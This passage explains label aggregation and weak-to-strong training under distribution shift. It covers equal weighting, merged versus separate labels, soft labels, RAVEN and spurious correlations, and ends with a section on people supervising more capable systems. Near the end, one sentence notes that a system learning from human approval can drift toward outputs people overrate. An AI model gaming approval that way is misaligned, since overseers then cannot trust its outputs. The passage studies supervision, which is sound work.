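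That case shows the main weakness of equal weights. They protect against a few labelers getting worse, but not against most of them being bad. On the hardest class of SST-5, equal weights scored 25.1%, lower than even the source-fitted weights at 28.3%. Cetinkaya and colleagues also tested eight models on finding a letter hidden in a long sequence. They fitted the weights with the letter at the end and tested them with it in the middle. Equal weights scored 48.6% and majority voting 40.1%, while the best single model scored 79.3%. They had replaced one model that coped well with the change, so this panel was unusually fragile, but source-fitted weights still reached 80.1%.

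The result of equal weighting also depends on the choice of panel, since running one language model with five prompts gives it five votes. Averaging probabilities can also lose information even when every labeler is good. In the rain example, the average forecast was 1/2 on a group of days of which two thirds were rainy. For two calibrated forecasters with independent evidence, averaging log-odds with a multiplier slightly above one half is just as simple and reduces the worst-case regret from 0.0625 to 0.0226.

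## Training a model on combined labels under shift

Running a panel of labelers on every post is expensive, so a platform can instead have the panel label a large sample once, combine the labels, and train a single model on them. This model, the *student*, can become more accurate than its training labels, but a change in the inputs can make it only as accurate as the combined labels, or less accurate.

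### Why a student can be better than its labels

Suppose 100 posts make the same threat in nearly the same words, so all of them are violations. Each post has one label, which is right 70% of the time, and the errors are independent, so about 30 labels are wrong. A student model that can't tell the posts apart learns to give them all the more common label. The chance that this label is wrong is below one in ten thousand, so the student is almost certainly right on all 100 posts.

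More generally, let $v(x)$ be the probability that a post with input $x$ is a violation, $e(x)$ the error rate of the labels there, and $q(x)$ the share of labels that say "violation". If errors are equally common in both classes,

$$q(x)-\tfrac12=\big(1-2e(x)\big)\big(v(x)-\tfrac12\big).$$

The more common label is therefore correct wherever the error rate $e(x)$ is below one half, even if that rate varies a lot between inputs. Where $e(x)$ is above one half, the more common label is wrong, and training on more data only makes the student predict that label with more confidence. In the earlier blind-spot example, where the majority vote was right on 78% of target items, averaging raises the student's accuracy to 80% at most, because it removes only the random errors.

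The student's pretraining can also keep it from learning the labelers' mistakes. A pretrained model already has features that describe its inputs, and further training often changes little more than how it uses them. If those features can't express the pattern in the labelers' mistakes, the student learns the closest pattern they can express, which may be the correct one. Unlike averaging, this can work even where the labelers share a blind spot. But it fails when the mistake is as easy to learn as the correct pattern. A rule such as "posts with this word are violations" is very easy to learn, and a more capable student can learn more complicated mistakes too.

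### Merging labels or keeping them separate

When each post has several labels, developers can merge them into one before training or train on all of them separately. With log loss, training on separate labels is the same as training on the share of votes. If two of three labelers flag a post, separate labels train the model to predict a probability of 0.67, while a majority vote trains it to predict 1. Merging removes errors but discards information about how close the vote was.

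Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, derived a condition for choosing between the two. They put an upper bound on the student's error for each method, assuming that label errors depend only on the true class. The bound for separate labels is lower when

$$\frac{\alpha_K}{1-1/\sqrt{r_K}}\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $\alpha_K$ is the amount by which merging $K$ labels lowers their error rate, $N$ is the number of items, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The factor $r_K\ge1$ measures how much the extra labels add to the effective sample size. The condition is easiest to meet when $N$ is small and merging hardly lowers the error rate. For instance, a majority vote of three labels lowers a 40% error rate only to 35.2%, but it lowers a 20% one to 10.4%.

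Wei and colleagues conclude that separate labels are better when the labels are very noisy or there are few labelers. The condition supports the claim about noise but not the claim about few labelers. Their 2022 preprint defines $r_K$ as the larger of 1 and $K\ln(1/\delta)/\big(2\ln^2(1+K/\delta)\big)$, so $r_K$ equals 1 for every panel of up to 26 labelers. The left side of the condition is then infinite, and the bound favors merging whenever merging removes any errors.

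The case for separate labels with small panels therefore rests on experiments. In simulations on small CIFAR-10 pictures, separate labels tended to do better with few labelers or high noise. Results with human labels were less clear. With three labels per picture and about 18% of the labels wrong, separate labels gave an accuracy of 89.8% and majority voting 89.5%. Wei and colleagues count this as favoring separate labels, but their test gave a p-value of 0.71, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On a dataset with fewer label errors, merging did better, with 81.7% against 80.8% at 49 labels per picture.

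Merging is also safer when the student is too simple to represent how often labelers flag each kind of post. Suppose short, medium and long messages are equally common. Labelers never flag short ones, and each flags 60% of the medium and long ones, which are all violations. The student is a straight line that predicts a violation above 0.5:

| Message | Share of labels that are flags | Line fitted to separate labels | Line fitted to merged labels |
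|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Medium | 60% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Long | 60% | 0.70 | 1.17 |

With separate labels, the student gets every medium message wrong, however many messages there are. The last column assumes each message has enough independent labels that the majority is always right. In this example, merging fixes the problem only when each message has at least eleven labels.

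Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, prove that for some distributions, training a linear model on separate labels gives a direction almost perpendicular to the right one, even when a linear classifier is optimal. Training on majority votes converges to an optimal classifier as the number of labels per item grows, provided the student's model class contains one. With three or more classes, a small error in the assumed form of the label probabilities is enough to make a model fitted to separate labels go wrong.

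These results are compatible with the argument for separate labels. Cheng and Duchi describe earlier work in which using every label was more efficient if the model could fully represent the labelers' uncertainty, while merging labels was more robust if it couldn't. Their guarantees assume independent labels and mostly require far more labels per item than platforms usually buy. They also concern models of the wrong form rather than changed inputs.

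### Soft labels outside the training domain

A *soft label* gives a probability for each class instead of a single answer. Both the vote share and the Dawid-Skene model provide soft labels. Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift*, compared eight ways of producing soft labels on four language and vision tasks, with test data from outside the training domain. In earlier work, no single method was best across tasks, so they proposed averaging the soft labels from several methods. For example, if the vote share gives 0.67 and Dawid-Skene gives 0.91, the student is trained to predict 0.79.

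Averaging soft labels gave better uncertainty estimates than individual soft labels or a majority vote in most settings, with about the same accuracy. Wright and Augenstein found the clearest improvement for highly subjective labels and a moderate amount of training data. The choice of method mattered less when there was very little data or a lot of it.

Their earlier draft, *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (2022), shows why accuracy against one answer key can mislead. It covered only language tasks and favored a more complicated average. In one task, student models learned to detect toxic comments using labels from raters chosen for their identity groups, then were tested against labels from a different pool of raters. Training on the majority vote gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, almost 20 points lower than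 training on the original annotations. Vote shares matched the answer key on 78.4% of the training comments and Dawid-Skene on 73.3%, yet students trained on the Dawid-Skene labels did better, because the raters had changed along with the comments.

### Weak-to-strong training

*Weak-to-strong training* means training a more capable model on labels from less capable ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the experimental setup in 2023 to study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. It has four steps:

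1. Train a small model on source data with true labels. This weak model stands in for the human supervisor.
2. Have it label new items.
3. Train a larger pretrained model on those labels.
4. For comparison, train another copy of the larger model on the true labels of the same items. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{student accuracy}-\text{weak accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy}-\text{weak accuracy}}.$$

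A value of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones, and a negative value means the student did worse than its supervisor. In one test on ordinary ImageNet photos, the weak model scored 54.9%, the student 66.8% and the ceiling 74.5%, so the student recovered 61% of the gap. The 2023 work found that strong students often surpass their supervisors, but all its data came from the same distribution.

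In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak model on clean ImageNet photos, then used it to label photos with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, noise and blur. A stronger model trained on those labels did worse than the weak model on 11 of the 19.

This count averages two versions of the experiment. The share recovered was negative for 6 kinds of corruption when the researchers used the weak model as it was, and for 14 when they retrained its last layer, although the listed accuracies show a tiny gain for one of the 14, fog. The student was never more than about 2 percentage points worse than its supervisor, but the bigger problem is how little it learned. With motion blur, the retrained weak model scored 13.0% and its student 12.1%, while the same student architecture reached 39.2% with true labels.

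The milder corruptions did less harm. With changed brightness, the student of the original weak model still recovered 40% of the gap. With heavy noise, the weak model classified only about 5% of photos correctly. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if the errors had been scattered evenly, the right class could still have been the most common label. The students' poor results suggest that the errors clustered on particular wrong classes, and averaging can't remove errors like that.

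### How RAVEN works

To make the student more robust, Jeon and colleagues use several weak models and learn how much to trust each one. Their method, RAVEN, works as follows:

1. Train several weak models on the source, usually three, with different random starting points.
2. Have all of them label the new items.
3. Select the items on which all the weak models predict the same class. Train the student on these alone, giving every weak model the same weight. This warm-up takes between 10% and 50% of the training steps.
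4. Switch to all the items. The student's target is now a weighted average of the weak models' outputs, $\sum_i\theta_if_i(x)$, with weights that sum to one.
5. Alternate between two updates: move the student toward this target, then adjust the weights to bring the target closer to the student's predictions.

For classification, the loss in the weight update is $\sum_i\theta_iC_i$, where $C_i$ is the cross-entropy between weak model $i$'s outputs and the student's. The update therefore shifts weight toward whichever weak model best matches the student. The Dawid-Skene loop also scores labelers against a provisional answer, but here that answer comes from the student, which sees the inputs.

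These are the results under shift with three weak models. Classification figures are accuracies in percent, and preference figures show how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before this training.

| Task | Weak model | Student of one weak model | Equal weights | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 43.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
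| Tumor tissue | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images | 26.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| Amazon reviews (Llama, 1B to 8B) | 68.2 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| Medical exams (Qwen 0.5B to Meditron 70B) | 25.7 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 36.4 |
| Preferences, helpful to harmless answers | 59.8 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 67.0 |
| Preferences, summaries to human-like answers | 57.5 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 83.0 |

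RAVEN did best on every task in the table. On the image tasks, Jeon and colleagues report a 55% improvement over equal weights, which is the relative increase in the share of the gap recovered, from about 10% to 16%. Accuracy rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points. The share recovered rose more on Amazon reviews, where the Llama student recovered 75% of the gap with RAVEN and 7% with equal weights. On the medical exams, the weak model was close to guessing, and RAVEN was hardly better than training on a single weak model.

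### Does agreement mark correct labels?

RAVEN often gives the most weight to the most accurate weak model, even though it uses no true labels. Jeon and colleagues explain this by assuming that the equally weighted panel makes nearly the same predictions as its best member, and that the weak models, or at least the best one, are very confident. During the warm-up, the student learns to imitate the panel. By the first assumption, the best weak model then matches the student most closely, so it has the lowest $C_i$ and gains weight.

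The argument depends almost entirely on the first assumption. Without it, the argument shows only that weight moves to the weak model closest to the panel's consensus, which can be the wrong model when labelers share errors.

In a hypothetical yes-or-no task, 20% of the items fall in a blind spot shared by labelers A and B. Both are right on 90% of the other items and always wrong in the blind spot, so each is 72% accurate overall. Labeler C is right on 85% of items both inside and outside the blind spot. All errors outside the blind spot are independent.

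All three agree on 58% of items, and 95% of these unanimous labels are right, so the warm-up set looks excellent. But in the blind spot, A and B are always wrong, so *every* unanimous label there is wrong. Those items make up 5% of the warm-up set. What happens next depends on whether the student learns the blind spot from them:

| What the student learns in the warm-up | Matches A and B | Matches C | Weight moves to |
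|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers on ordinary items, wrong ones in the blind spot | 92% | 71% | A and B |
| Right answers everywhere | 72% | 85% | C |

In the first case, the student stays at 80% accuracy. In the second, it relies increasingly on C, whose random errors average out, and its accuracy can approach 100%. The votes are identical in both cases, so the student's existing knowledge has to distinguish the cases. It must do so before the weights start to adapt, because after that each update reinforces the previous one.

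The experiments don't test this directly, since none of them deliberately introduces a shared error. On the image tasks, the warm-up added little by itself, raising the share recovered with equal weights from 10.4% to 10.7%. Adaptive weights without a warm-up recovered 14.3%, and both together recovered 16.1%, so most of the benefit came from the weights rather than from treating unanimous labels as correct. A student trained only on the best weak model, chosen with the true labels, recovered 15.0%, about the same as RAVEN. This suggests that the consensus usually pointed to a good weak model on these datasets.

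RAVEN tended to give the highest weight to the wrong model when the weak models' accuracies were further apart, and so when the choice mattered more. On wildlife cameras, the standard deviation of these accuracies was 9.8 percentage points in runs where RAVEN chose the wrong model and 7.1 in runs where it chose correctly. On tumor tissue, it was 6.9 and 3.4 points, respectively. RAVEN never chose the wrong model on satellite images.

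In the main experiments, the weak models shared an architecture and training data and differed mainly in their random starting points, so they probably shared many errors. Jeon and colleagues also tried weak models with different architectures or different training data. RAVEN still had the highest average accuracy, by 1.8 and 1.0 points over the next best method. This is some evidence that RAVEN works with more varied weak models. But variety makes shared errors less likely, so these experiments don't test the dangerous case, in which the weak models make the same errors.

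### When the groups are in different proportions

A shift can also harm the student if the weak model and the student are trained on different mixtures of the same groups. In a standard example, a classifier learns to recognise waterbirds partly by the water behind them, because few training photos show waterbirds on land. The link between background and label is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that the background usually goes with the label but doesn't determine it. Photos with unusual backgrounds are the minority group.

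Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse this with linear regression on pretrained features. The weak model and the student both have the features that determine the answer, but they represent the background differently. Let $m_w$ be the minority's share of the weak model's training data, $m_s$ its share of the student's data, and $m_t$ its share of the test data. If the two models' background features don't overlap at all and the student has plenty of items, their expected errors are proportional to

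$$\text{weak model: }\;p+D(m_t-m_w)^2,\qquad\text{student: }\;1+D(m_s-m_w)^2.$$

The number $p$ is one more than the number of background features the weak model uses, and $D$ measures how far apart the groups are in those features. With $p=3$, $D=20$ and a test set that is half minority, the formulas give:

| Minority share, weak model's data | Minority share, student's data | Weak model's error | Student's error |
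|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 50% | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 10% | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The student improves most when its data have the same proportions as the weak model's, even if those proportions are badly unbalanced. In the last row, the student is worse than its supervisor, and more unlabeled items won't help.

The weak model has small, partly random errors in how it uses the background. The student has no matching background features, so it learns only the average effect of those errors over its own items. This effect is smallest when the student's mix matches the one that trained the weak model, much as a regression line is most precise near the average of the data used to fit it. Averaging over more items would not remove the errors, because the weak model repeats the same mistake on the same input every time, but the student's knowledge limits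 how much of them it learns. When the two models' features overlap more, the student copies more of the errors, and the best proportions for training it can move away from those used to train the weak model.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets with up to ten pairs of pretrained models. When the weak model's data were balanced, a larger minority share in the student's data increased the gain. When the minority made up 5% or less of the weak model's data, the student gained if its own data had the same proportions, but the gain shrank as its data became more balanced. Balancing the student's data without also fixing the labels can therefore make the student worse.

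Their remedy doesn't require knowing which group an item belongs to. After normal weak-to-strong training, they keep only the items on which the student is most confident and retrain it on the weak labels of those items. They also replace log loss with

$$\frac{1-s^q}{q},$$

where $s$ is the student's probability for the weak label and $q$ is between 0 and 1. If the student gives a label a probability of 0.01, log loss is 4.6, but this loss is only 1.8 when $q=0.5$. A wrong weak label therefore has less power to overturn a confident student.

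Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and proportions. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the datasets. Accuracy on the worst group also rose, by 21% on the waterbird photos and by 4% and 8% on two other datasets. Removing the confidence filter lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, which was more than going back to log loss did in most settings.

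The filter works partly by removing minority items, which brings the student's proportions closer to those of an unbalanced weak model. Even so, the worst-group results suggest that it helped the minority. The student can also be confident and wrong, so the filter has the same weakness as a warm-up on unanimous labels. The theory doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that the weak model would become perfectly accurate with enough labeled data, which a weak model with a permanent blind spot would not.

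### People supervising more capable systems

These experiments use a small model in place of a person and a larger one in place of a system that exceeds human ability. Because the true labels exist, researchers can measure how much the student learned, which they couldn't do with a system whose work no person can check. The main mechanisms don't depend on the labelers being machines. People who judge unfamiliar work face the same kind of shift, and Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who reads scans from an unfamiliar machine.

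The failures are more informative than the successes. Fog and noise are simple changes that no one designed to deceive the supervisor. If they can leave a student no more accurate than its training labels, developers shouldn't assume that a capable system will correct its supervisors' mistakes.

People also seem likely to do better than these weak models, because they can notice that a case is unfamiliar, spend longer on it, consult a colleague, use tools, or decline to answer. The networks in the corruption tests had to label every photo, including kinds they got wrong 95% of the time. Someone would probably notice supervision this poor, at least if some true labels were available.

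Other differences make the experiments too optimistic. People share education, culture and written instructions, so a panel of people may have more errors in common than models with different random starts. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that random starts may not capture the diversity of human annotators. A language model is also pretrained on human writing that contains many human mistakes, which may make them easy for it to reproduce. An image model has no comparable exposure to a small network's errors.

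The tasks are also within human ability. The larger models' pretrained features already separate animals or satellite scenes well, as the ceilings show, so weak labels mostly have to indicate which existing knowledge the student should use. It is unclear whether a system would have equally suitable features for questions that no person can answer. The items in these experiments are fixed, whereas a system that learns from human approval changes what people see and can drift toward outputs that people overrate, as happened with panels of reward models.

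On balance, the experiments support the warning more strongly than any particular remedy. RAVEN's success depends on how much the weak models' errors overlap, which its experiments neither controlled nor measured. A more direct test would use human novices who share a known misconception, a task that experts can grade, and a student model pretrained on text that contains the same misconception.
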